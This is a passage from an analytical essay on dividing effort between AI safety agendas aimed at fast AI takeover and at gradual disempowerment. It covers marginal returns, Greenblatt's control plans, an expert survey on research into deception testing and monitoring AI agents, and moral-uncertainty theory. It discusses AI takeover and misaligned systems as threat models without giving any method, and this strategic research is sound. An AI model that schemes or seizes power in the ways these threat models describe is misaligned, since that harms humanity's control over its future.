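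The baseline also includes everything other people will do. Dividing a field's total effect by the number of people in it gives the average contribution, which is usually larger than the marginal one. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers takes 1 point off the risk. Growing from 1 researcher to 1,024 then takes off 10 points, or about 0.01 per researcher, but the last one to join takes off only 0.0014, about a seventh of the average.

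Some work also needs years to have an effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and college students and support for junior politicians, who would need time to reach influential offices, are both much less valuable in the 2027 scenario. Agenda B probably includes such work, which is one reason its effect could be much larger if the danger is gradual.

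### Why extra work may count for more in fast scenarios

In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety researchers should focus on scenarios with a fast takeoff, in which AI takes months, weeks or days to go from roughly matching people to far exceeding them in almost everything. A fast takeover can happen without a fast takeoff, since AI systems could seize power suddenly after years of slow progress. But a fast takeoff leaves less time to notice and prevent a takeover.

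In a slow takeoff, researchers would be able to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would also see the danger. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine public support at least as strong as support for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. One more project would make little difference among so many. In a fast takeoff, there would be little safety work beyond what people had already done, so an extra project now would add proportionally more.

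*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns a closely related argument into a formula and compares AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Cotton-Barratt argues that when we have very little idea how hard a problem is, our chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. An extra unit of work then raises that chance in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total work done by the time a solution is needed. If each doubling of work adds 10 percentage points, adding 100 researcher-years to 1,000 gains about 1.4 points, while adding them to 10,000 gains about 0.14.

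The value of work on early AI, divided by the value of work on late AI, is the product of three ratios. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford estimated each one.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI to probability of late AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, compared with late AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on late AI to total work on early AI | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

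With the medians, the result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on early AI is about three times as valuable even though early AI is much less likely. Combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later and the two fields keep growing exponentially. This model replaces the third ratio with the work already done on each problem and omits the relevance ratio. The medians then give 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two models, but says different assumptions about diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

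All this uncertainty is about estimates, since the comparison already has a common unit: both problems end in existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt assumes that averting either is equally valuable. Applying the argument to gradual disempowerment would also require the exchange rate d and evidence that a slow danger attracts a lot of work. That is plausible for a slow takeoff that frightens people, but less so for a loss of influence without any single alarming event.

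The assumption about returns matters most if the problem is very hard. A reader of the 2014 essay asked whether the argument depends on the initial likelihood of success. If it takes 10,000 researcher-years to make any progress and a fast takeoff leaves time for only 1,000, extra work in the fast scenario achieves almost nothing. The answer in the discussion was that this should change the estimates only modestly, because none of the arguments about the problem's difficulty is very robust. Without knowing where the hard part lies, we should spread our expectations over many levels of required effort, including low ones.

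Forethought makes a different objection, that neglect is only part of what makes work valuable. With more time, people who work on AI safety could raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six.

A future without AI takeover may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Two contributors to the note estimated its value, and both put it highest for the 2035 scenario. One thought it 29% better than in the 2027 scenario and the other 54%, mainly because they expect power to be more concentrated if AI arrives sooner. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it by about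 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The benefit of an agenda then depends on whether the extra resource is labour or money. Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction, but that funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a short time.

The two contributors agreed much more closely on the ratio than on the value itself, which they estimated at 0.27 and 0.068 for the 2035 scenario, a fourfold difference. They also acknowledge that they could have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on a different day.

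### Whether work on gradual risks can wait

Tom Davidson similarly thinks the slow pace of gradual disempowerment favours leaving work on it for later. An AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop by the time it is obviously coming, and powerful systems or people will resist attempts to stop it. A gradual process gives people time to watch what is happening, and they will understand it much better then than anyone does now. They could also use advanced AI to help, unless it is severely misaligned. Everyone would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing power.

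The reply is that gradual disempowerment weakens the institutions that would have to respond. Voters and workers might recognise the problem only after their votes and strikes had stopped mattering. Governments may also be less capable today than Davidson's argument requires. In his attempt at the best case for the threat, Davidson imagines people choosing AI systems that play down the danger and treating warnings as attacks on their status. Hundreds of officials, executives and company owners might then have to agree on a remedy while many denied anything was wrong.

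Suppose there is a probability w that society will later do by itself whatever the agendas would achieve against gradual disempowerment. The entries in that column of the two-agenda example then shrink to 1 − w of their size. If d is 1, the scores are

A: 2 + 0.5(1 − w)

B: 0.5 + 4(1 − w)

and B is better as long as w is below about 57%. Someone confident that institutions will cope should choose A, and someone who expects them to fail should choose B.

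1 − w affects the scores in the same way as d, because each multiplies a whole column. Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment can wait may therefore give the two agendas the same scores as someone who thinks it would not be very bad. But Davidson's argument is a forecast about institutions, and people can test parts of it, for example by looking at how governments respond as AI replaces the first large groups of workers. Such evidence would not change the mind of someone whose low score comes from a judgement about the value of self-government.

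Deferring the work also requires a way to notice when to begin. Someone has to decide in advance which changes would count as a warning and then measure them, so that part of agenda B can't be deferred.

### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible situations by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. More political will allows more time for safety work. The paper describes a plan for each of five situations, although its title lists only four plans.

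| Plan | Who supports safety work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong international cooperation | Spend about 10 years on safety and keep the takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | The US government | Secure 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| C | A leading AI company | Use its lead of 2 to 9 months for safety, then hand the work over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily |
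| D | A small team inside a company, with little backing | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. He combines each situation's risk with its likelihood and concludes that most effort should go to plans C and D. This makes the staff and leadership of AI companies especially important.

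Plan E is the riskiest situation but doesn't get the most effort, because 75% is only an upper limit on the risk that work under it could remove. Inventing a new safety technique removes very little if no one at the company will use it. Under plan A people would use it, but there are only 7 points left to remove, and many others would be working on them. Technical work probably has its largest marginal effect where the risk is still high and somebody is willing to act on the results, which fits C and D better than A or E.

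Political work has a different kind of benefit, because it can change which situation we are in. If a campaign moved 1 percentage point of probability from plan E to plan A, it would lower the total risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 points. A calculation that held the probabilities of the five situations fixed would leave out this benefit.

The plans can be compared directly because the catastrophe is AI takeover in all of them, although the estimates are rough personal judgements. Removing a percentage point of risk under plan C is worth as much as removing one under plan D, unless the futures that follow differ in value. The ranking doesn't include gradual disempowerment, so the plans can't be used to decide how to divide effort between agendas A and B.

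### Ratings by experts

Asking many experts might give better numbers than relying on one. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

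The statement about importance was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement about tractability was that about $10 million of additional targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table gives some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

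| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
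| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Respondents preferred practical work to theory, and nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Several areas of security engineering scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger programmes lasting several years. If so, $100 million could achieve much more than ten times what $10 million would, so an estimate of marginal benefit has to specify how much money is added.

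The exact ranking is sensitive to individual ratings. If one of the three people who gave capability forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its promise score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

More responses would help with this, but promise would still not measure conditional benefit. An expert who thinks fast takeover is unlikely may give tests for deception a low importance rating, even if the tests would work very well against it. The rating already includes the expert's credence, so a funder who multiplied it by a credence in fast takeover would count the probability twice. The threshold for severe harm is also far below existential catastrophe, so an area could be rated 5 for preventing industrial accidents that kill a few hundred people.

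Multiplying the ratings creates a further problem, because an agreement scale has no true zero. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" scores 5 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, giving a product of 17.5. "Evaluation methodology and metrics" scores 4.14 and 4.2, giving 17.4. If the same five answers are numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the products become 10.0 and 10.05, and the order reverses. A larger sample would not fix this, because the problem comes from the scale itself.

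A question that measured conditional benefit would specify the threat model and require an answer in percentage points. For example, respondents could estimate how much another $10 million for an area would reduce the chance of catastrophe if fast takeover is the true model, and then do the same for gradual disempowerment. The survey left out governance and sociotechnical work, so it included nothing like agenda B.

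Better questions would still depend on whether experts can tell good projects from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in *TASTE* to test whether AI models could do the same. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four people judging each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

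Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, they agreed with each other's strongly confident judgements 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept as labels only the confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher agreed with the label 83% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched the labels 60% of the time.

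The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody knows which proposals would reduce the risk. All the proposals were for empirical work on AI systems, such as controlling or overseeing them. That is agenda A's field, and comparing two projects within it should be easier than comparing one of them with a policy to protect people's incomes.

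Baig and colleagues also analysed why the researchers disagreed. Misreadings, confusing text, unclear prompts and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37% of the disagreements, and different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%. In another 21%, the researchers rated a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty differently, or disagreed on how to combine the three. This last group looks more like the result of lacking a common unit for value, but the question the researchers were asked may explain part of it. If they had been estimating the reduction in risk, importance and tractability would both have been part of the estimate, and novelty would have mattered only because someone else might otherwise do the work.

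### Agendas that help in one case and do harm in another

Some entries in the table could be negative. A tool that tracks what millions of AI agents are doing could stop a takeover, but it could also help a state control its citizens once it no longer depends on them. Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues wanted more money for monitoring AI agents, but pointed out that it overlaps with surveillance. They thought funders should favour monitoring that governments don't directly control.

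Suppose that for this reason agenda A raised the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe by 3 points instead of lowering it by 1. Its score would be 2 − 1.5d, so it would do more harm than good if d were above 4/3. In the original example, A was better than doing nothing at any value of d, and d mattered only for comparing A with B. When an agenda helps in one case and harms in the other, we need some idea of d to know whether to fund it at all.

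Combining agendas can remove this difficulty. If the effects of A and B add up, together they reduce each risk by 5 points, which is an improvement whatever d is. Changing A might be cheaper, for example by giving independent bodies control of the monitoring, as the respondents suggested.

An agenda can also change which threat model is true. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than other designs, so it would be bad to have in a fast takeoff. But because it is opaque, it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They think a slow takeoff is so much better that we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic designs. In their view, technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing what to work on, but it is a mistake to assume one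 when choosing a strategy that affects the takeoff's speed.

With the baseline risks of 24% and 40%, suppose a policy shifts 5 percentage points of probability from fast takeover to gradual disempowerment and changes nothing else. If a future without catastrophe is equally good under both models, the gain is

0.05 × (24 − 40d)

This is a gain of 0.8 points if d is 0.2, nothing if d is 0.6, and a loss of 0.8 points if d is 1. So slowing AI down could be good or bad overall, even if we knew exactly how much it would change the probabilities. If slowing down also gave people time to reduce the 40%, the gain would be larger, but we would again have to forecast how much they would achieve.

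### When one danger affects the other

The credence-weighted sum treats fast takeover and gradual disempowerment as alternatives. If both dangers exist in the same world, preventing one catastrophe is worth less when the other is likely to happen. Forethought makes this point about work to prevent AI takeover and work to improve the future if there is no takeover, each of which is worth more if the other succeeds.

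Suppose that people have to avoid first a fast takeover and then gradual disempowerment, and that either would destroy everything of value. With the same baseline risks, the chance of avoiding both is 0.76 × 0.60 = 45.6%.

| Work done | Chance of avoiding both | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agenda | 0.76 × 0.60 = 45.6% | |
| Agenda A | 0.80 × 0.61 = 48.8% | 3.2 points |
| Agenda B | 0.77 × 0.68 = 52.4% | 6.8 points |
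| Both agendas | 0.81 × 0.69 = 55.9% | 10.3 points |

The separate gains add up to 10.0 points, slightly less than the agendas achieve together. The difference is small here because neither agenda changes its risk by much. A high baseline risk matters more. B's 8-point reduction in the risk of gradual disempowerment would raise the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by only 2 points at the 75% takeover risk that Greenblatt gives for plan E, compared with 7.4 points at the 7% he gives for plan A.

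One danger can also make the other more likely, since weakened institutions may be easier to take over. Suppose fast takeover is the true model, and the risk of takeover is 31.5% if institutions have weakened and 19% if they have not. With a 40% chance that they weaken, the average risk is 24%. If agenda B lowers that chance to 32%, the average falls to 23%. This reduction would account for all of B's 1 point under fast takeover in the two-agenda example. Someone who had estimated that point from B's other effects, such as making society less dependent on AI suppliers, would have to add this reduction to it, without counting any effect twice.

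We can make addition valid again by replacing the two threat models with complete histories that can't overlap: a takeover of healthy institutions, a takeover after they have weakened, permanent disempowerment without a takeover, and no catastrophe. An agenda's benefit is then the change in each history's probability multiplied by that history's value, summed over all four. Estimating those changes is harder than filling in four entries, because it requires a view of how each danger affects the other. But if a takeover is equally bad whether or not institutions had weakened first, d is still the only exchange rate needed.

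## When value judgements differ as well as forecasts

The calculations so far have mostly used one value function at a time. But a person may be unsure whether humanity losing control is bad in itself or only because of what happens to people afterwards, and a funder may take advice from people who judge by different standards. Better forecasts would not resolve that uncertainty or the difference in standards.

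### Two moral views and two values of d

Suppose someone is certain what each catastrophe would be like but undecided between two moral views. On the welfare view, only people's wellbeing matters. Gradual disempowerment leaves people fairly comfortable and does a fifth as much damage to their wellbeing as a fast takeover, so d is 0.2. On the control view, humanity's control over its own future also matters. Both catastrophes destroy that control, so the losses are closer in size, and d is 0.6.

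| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view (d = 0.2) | 2.1 | 1.3 | A by 0.8 |
| Control view (d = 0.6) | 2.3 | 2.9 | B by 0.6 |

With a credence of 0.5 in each view, averaging the rows gives 2.2 for A and 2.1 for B. But the rows are in different units, because each is measured in percentage points off the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe, and the value of a point depends on how bad that catastrophe is on the view in question. Averaging the rows assumes that it is equally bad on both views.

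Let k be the loss from a fast takeover on the control view divided by the loss on the welfare view. B's lead of 0.6 is then multiplied by k, so B is better when k is above 4/3. Someone who counts losing control as a further loss on top of lost welfare has a reason to set k above 1, but they can't work out how far above from the table, because each d compares two losses within a single view.

### Maximizing expected choice-worthiness

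Philosophers use the term choice-worthiness for the strength of the reasons for an option according to one moral theory. The rule of maximizing expected choice-worthiness is to choose the option a with the highest value of

EC(a) = Σ C(T) × CW(a, T)

where C(T) is the credence in theory T and CW(a, T) is the choice-worthiness of the option if T is true. Uncertainty about facts goes inside CW. In the two-agenda example, each row of the table is already an average over the two threat models, and the rule then averages the rows.

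*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) motivates the rule with a doctor who has one dose of a drug for a human and two chimpanzees with the same illness. She can cure the human, cure both chimpanzees, or split the dose, which cures the human almost completely and the chimpanzees partially. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the dose is worth 99 if their welfare counts for nothing and 199 if it counts as much as a human's, which averages 149, while neither alternative averages more than 100. Splitting is not the best option on either view, but anything else seems reckless. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2019) defends the general idea that both the credence in a theory and how much is at stake according to it should count.

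The doctor's case is easy because curing the human is worth 100 on both views. If every number on the second view were a thousand times smaller, she should give the whole dose to the human.

### Average and total utilitarianism

Finding a common unit for different theories is called the problem of intertheoretic comparison. It arises even between total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's happiness, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by happiness per person.

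Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, from x to x/2. Total happiness rises by 6 billion times x, and average happiness falls by x/2. If we use these numbers as they stand, the policy comes out better unless we are more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism. Hedden thinks this result is crazy.

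We could multiply the values on the average view by some large number. With a factor of 12 billion and equal credence in each theory, the two would balance exactly in this case. For the same fall in average happiness, total utilitarianism would then outweigh average utilitarianism if the population grew beyond 24 billion, and be outweighed if it grew less. With a different factor, the theories would balance at a different population, and Hedden finds nothing in either theory that favours one factor over another.

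### The case against comparison

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) lists philosophers who doubt that we can compare differences in choice-worthiness across moral theories. Hudson, Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman, and perhaps Hedden, think we never can. Broome thinks we almost never can, and uses average and total utilitarianism as an example.

Some of the sceptical arguments rely on particular cases. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney, who rejects the sceptics' conclusion, imagines someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. If this person ought to kill one innocent person whenever that would save at least seven others, it is hard to see why the threshold should be seven rather than six or twelve. Hudson doubted that anyone could explain such an equivalence. Gustafsson and Torpman add that the theories a person takes seriously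 may share no judgement from which to start.

Cases like these can show only that some comparisons fail. In Ittay Nissan-Rozen's work, MacAskill and colleagues find a more general argument that would rule out all such comparisons.

1. What it means for one difference in choice-worthiness to be larger than another, within a theory, is settled by how the theory ranks gambles. For example, B lies exactly halfway between A and C if B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C.
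2. A ranking of gambles leaves the unit open. Multiplying all the numbers by 1,000 gives the same ranking.
3. There is nothing more to a theory's choice-worthiness than this ranking.
4. So nothing makes a unit on one theory larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another.

In the two-agenda example, the ranking of gambles on the welfare view implies that reducing the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point is worth as much as reducing the chance of gradual disempowerment by 5 points. On the control view, it is worth as much as a reduction of 1.67 points. If the third premise is true, there is nothing further to find out, and k has no value. Tomasik reached the same conclusion about the elephants when the uncertainty was about which value function to accept.

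MacAskill and colleagues reject the third premise because two theories can rank all options alike and still differ in how much is at stake. For example, Sophie believes that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could have concluded that family ties add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought, or that she has such ties to everyone, in which case strangers matter more. Her ranking of options would be the same either way.

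Views about human control can differ in the same way. Someone who used to think that a life in a self-governing society was worth twice as much as an equally comfortable life without power might come to think the two are equal. The explanation might be that self-government was never worth anything in itself, or that powerless people have some other kind of dignity that is worth just as much. If the second explanation is correct, more is at stake in a takeover that kills people. The example shows that the third premise needs a defence, but it doesn't prove that the difference is real, since a sceptic can say that Sophie has one theory and two ways of describing it.

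### Anchoring on a shared judgement

If two theories agree about some difference in value, that difference could serve as the unit. Jacob Ross proposed this in 2006, and Andrew Sepielli worked out a version in 2009. Sepielli looked for three outcomes that both theories rank in the same order, with the same ratio between the gaps in value, and then gave those outcomes the same values on both theories. He later abandoned the method because it can lead to contradictions.

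In an example from Hedden, three worlds have one inhabitant each, with happiness of 10, 4 and 2. On both average and total utilitarianism, the gap in value between the first and second worlds is three times the gap between the second and third, so we assign the worlds values of 10, 4 and 2 on both theories. If each world instead has two people at the same level of happiness, the theories still agree about the ratio of the gaps, but the values are 10, 4 and 2 on the average view and 20, 8 and 4 on the total view. Had we started by matching the theories' values in the two-person worlds, a unit of total happiness would have been worth half as much.

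Which safety agenda to fund can depend on the population size at which we equate the total and average views. Suppose a fast takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people and halve the happiness of the survivors, while gradual disempowerment would kill nobody but make everyone 30% less happy. Leaving future generations aside, the takeover destroys 75% of total happiness and 50% of average happiness, and gradual disempowerment destroys 30% of each. The loss from gradual disempowerment as a fraction of the loss from takeover, d, is therefore 0.4 on the total view, where agenda A leads by 0.1, and 0.6 on the average view, where agenda B leads by 0.6. If we equate the two views in one-person worlds, the takeover is 12 billion times as bad on the total view as on the average view, and A wins easily at equal credence. If we equate them in worlds of 8 billion people, the takeover is 1.5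 times as bad on the total view, and B wins.

Tarsney looks for agreement about what is valuable instead of agreement about ratios. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is. She knows how much beauty would be worth a unit of pleasure if beauty is good, so she can measure everything in units of pleasure and multiply the value of beauty by her credence that it is good.

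The welfare view and the control view are related in the same way. Suppose a fast takeover destroys 100 units of wellbeing and gradual disempowerment destroys 20. If control matters in itself, losing it adds 100 to the loss in both cases. The losses on the control view are then 200 and 120, so d is 0.6, as in the table, and k is 2. With a credence of 0.5 that control matters in itself, the expected losses are 150 and 70. The combined d is 0.47, just above the break-even value of 3/7, so B is better.

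But one could also anchor the two views on the badness of one of the catastrophes, and the result would be different.

| What both views are assumed to agree on | Loss from fast takeover (welfare view, control view) | Loss from gradual disempowerment (welfare view, control view) | Combined d | Better agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of wellbeing | 100, 200 | 20, 120 | 0.47 | B |
| The badness of a fast takeover | 100, 100 | 20, 60 | 0.40 | A |
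| The badness of gradual disempowerment | 100, 33 | 20, 20 | 0.30 | A |

The first row is the most plausible for this pair of views, because the control view is the welfare view with something added. In the other two rows, a unit of wellbeing is worth less once control also matters, and it is hard to see why pain should be less bad because powerlessness is bad too.

Tarsney acknowledges that the method works only if the shared good has the same value on both theories, and that it may not. For example, a person might accept the welfare view only if there are objective moral facts, and the control view only if morality consists of whatever people happen to care about. Wellbeing could then matter to different degrees on the two views. MacAskill and colleagues object more fundamentally that Tarsney requires people to treat a shared good as equally valuable on every theory unless they can explain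 why it is not, and the sceptic disputes this requirement.

Even a rough comparison can be useful. Suppose the person isn't sure whether the control view adds a new good or partly reinterprets the old one, and can say only that k is between 1 and 2. Then B is better if their credence in the control view is above about 57%, and A is better if it is below 40%. The choice depends on the exact value of k only for credences between these figures.

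Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories that share enough content to be compared. An absolute duty never to hand over political authority to machines would probably fall outside the class that contains the welfare and control views. He suggests that people may need to settle conflicts between classes with a rule that doesn't compare the stakes.

### Whether extinction can fix the unit

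Almost everyone who works on AI safety thinks extinction would be terrible, so it looks like a natural shared case for comparing threat models. Sepielli once suggested that a few very clear cases might define a unit of choice-worthiness, much as a metal cylinder near Paris used to define the kilogram. If extinction were one of these cases, then on every view the loss from gradual disempowerment would be some fraction or multiple of the loss from extinction.

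Moral views can agree that extinction is terrible, or even that it is the worst thing that could happen, and still disagree about how bad it is. To share a unit of value, they have to agree on the size of the loss, and some of the main ones don't. If only people now alive count, the loss is their lives and whatever else they care about. On total utilitarianism, it also includes the lives of everyone who would have come later. MacAskill and colleagues put the number of people now alive at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. With 10 trillion future people, extinction is about 1,400 times as bad on the total view as on the view that counts only people now alive, provided that both give a present life the same value.

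Suppose a fast takeover kills everyone, while gradual disempowerment leaves people now alive comfortable but wastes the long-term future. For someone who cares only about people now alive, d is 0 and A leads by 1.5. For a total utilitarian, d is 1 and B leads by 2. If we assume that extinction is equally bad on both views, B is better once credence in total utilitarianism exceeds 43%. If we assume instead that a present life is equally valuable on both views, a credence of about 0.05% is enough.

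MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equate the value of present lives across moral theories, and they accept that total utilitarianism will then decide nearly every choice that affects the long-term future. They compare this to the physicist Edward Teller's worry before the first atomic test that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility dominated the calculation until physicists ruled it out, but nobody would have responded by pretending that the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. It troubles them that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can outweigh everything else, but this also happens when the uncertainty is purely factual.

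The reply is persuasive if present lives are worth the same on both views. People arguing about the atmosphere can assume this, because they all use the same values to judge how bad the destruction of the planet would be.

### A scale that belongs to no theory

In their own account, MacAskill and colleagues compare theories without relying on a shared judgement. They start from a debate about mass. Some philosophers think mass is only a matter of how objects compare, so a universe in which everything had twice the mass would be the same universe. Others think each object has its own quantity of mass, so the two universes would differ. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choice-worthiness. If each option has its own quantity of choice-worthiness, we can compare how much it would have if one theory were true with how much it would have if another were.

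If they are right, k can have a true value, but their account doesn't give us a way to measure it. They say that every theory has infinitely many counterparts with the same ranking but higher or lower stakes, and that we should divide our credence among them as we do in the rest of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. A version of the control view on which losing control is a million times worse than all the deaths in a takeover combined seems much less plausible than one on which the two are similarly bad.

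Dividing credence this way brings back the problem of averaging ratios. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4. If we hold the stakes on the welfare view fixed, the average k is 2.25 and B is better. If we hold the stakes on the control view fixed, the average of 1/k is 1.125 and A is better. To avoid this, we would have to place each view on the universal scale separately, but few people have intuitions about where a view belongs on a scale without comparing it with another.

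Sepielli suggested blame as a more familiar scale. If an action deserves equal blame on two theories, it would be equally wrong on both. Hedden objects that theories can disagree about blame for reasons unrelated to how wrong an action is. For example, no one deserves blame on a theory that denies free will. Blame is also an awkward measure for gradual disempowerment, which may result from millions of small decisions that nobody could be much blamed for, so the loss would look small however bad the outcome.

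Another approach, from Jacob Ross, is to work backwards from what it seems reasonable to do. If someone divided between Peter Singer's views on animals and traditional morality should avoid veal whenever their credence in Singer's theory exceeds 1%, then eating veal matters a hundred times as much on Singer's theory as on traditional morality. In the two-agenda example, a person who thinks they should switch from A to B when their credence in the control view passes 40% has a k of 2.

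Hedden replies that this is circular if the purpose of the rule is to find out what to do. It could still make a person's decisions consistent, because a k inferred from one pair of agendas applies to every other pair. Hedden grants this but says he has hardly any intuitions about such cases, and suspects the same is true of most readers. A grantmaker who has made hundreds of these decisions may have more intuitions, though some may just be habits.

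### Experience as the reference point

St. Jules points out that we know from our own experience how bad pain is, which gives us a reference point outside moral theory. Rival theories of consciousness are all meant to explain that same experience, so he holds its value fixed across them, even though they differ on what else resembles it.

This works fairly well for part of d. People have been hungry, ill and afraid, and some have lived under governments they couldn't influence or lost the work that gave them a place in society. They can use those experiences to judge what life would be like for survivors of either catastrophe, whichever theory of wellbeing is correct. That is also a reason to hold the value of wellbeing fixed between the welfare view and the control view. But no one has experienced the absence of future generations, and humanity's control over the distant future probably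 isn't something anyone experiences.

St. Jules also points out that we have more than one reference point, such as relieving a certain pain and satisfying a considered preference. If we don't know how they compare, the two-envelopes problem returns. He suggests doing the whole calculation once for each reference point. We can combine the results in a weighted sum if we know how the reference points compare; otherwise, we need a method that doesn't require comparing them. For the two agendas, this could mean one calculation based on physical suffering and another based on people's preference for governing themselves. If B comes out ahead in both calculations, the person doesn't need to know how the two reference points compare.

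St. Jules doubts his own argument in one case, the comparison between total utilitarianism and person-affecting views. Stefan Riedener argues that people who become unsure between the two should treat their reasons to help existing people as equally strong on both views, since it would be strange to conclude that they had always badly misjudged such ordinary reasons. St. Jules replies that the reasons themselves may differ. On some person-affecting views, what matters is that things go well from the standpoint of someone who exists, and wellbeing is not a quantity to be produced. Both views would then imply that we should save a drowning child, but they would not share any judgement about an amount of value.

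### One person's doubts and a funder's advisers

How much these replies help depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) contrasts two people who are unsure whether to eat fish. One can't decide which moral philosopher to trust, Peter Singer or W. D. Ross. Even if both philosophers had listed a value for every option, this person would have no reason to think that the two lists used the same unit.

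The other person, Inti, has conflicting intuitions. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible and gives eating the fish a value of 1, a neutral act 0 and going without −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and, keeping the same unit in mind, gives eating the fish −6. Going without stays at −1 because her frustration would be the same. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating the fish averages −2.5 and going without averages −1. The comparison is justified because she built both sets of values herself.

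Suppose one adviser tells a funder that A is better by 0.8, and another says that B is better by 0.6. The funder can't subtract one number from the other, because the advisers' units may not be equal even if both call them percentage points of existential risk. Asking both advisers to rate extinction at 100 would make their reports look alike, but it wouldn't make the units equal.

The funder could instead try what Inti did. The advisers would explain what they think people lose in each catastrophe, and the funder would rate those losses under each set of assumptions while holding something fixed, such as the badness of one early death. This puts the losses on a common scale, but the scale is the funder's, and an adviser may not recognise their view in it. The method also fails if the funder defers to an adviser because the funder has no intuitions on the subject.

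### Averaging over facts and values together

Even with an agreed unit, a person who is unsure about both facts and values has to decide what to average. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2019) shows that there are several possible choices, which can rank the same options differently.

In their example, a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral views and must compare two options. The first has a certain outcome, which is worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. The second has an even chance of leading to an outcome worth 4 on both views or one worth 0 on both. Caution about risk is correct on both views, so the second option is worth only 1 on either view, although its average value is 2. In safety work, the first option could be a policy that is sure to preserve people's political influence, when the only doubt is whether that influence matters.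 The second could be a research project that might produce a way to contain misaligned systems, when nobody doubts that containing them would be good.

| What the person averages | Certain effect, disputed value | Uncertain effect, agreed value |
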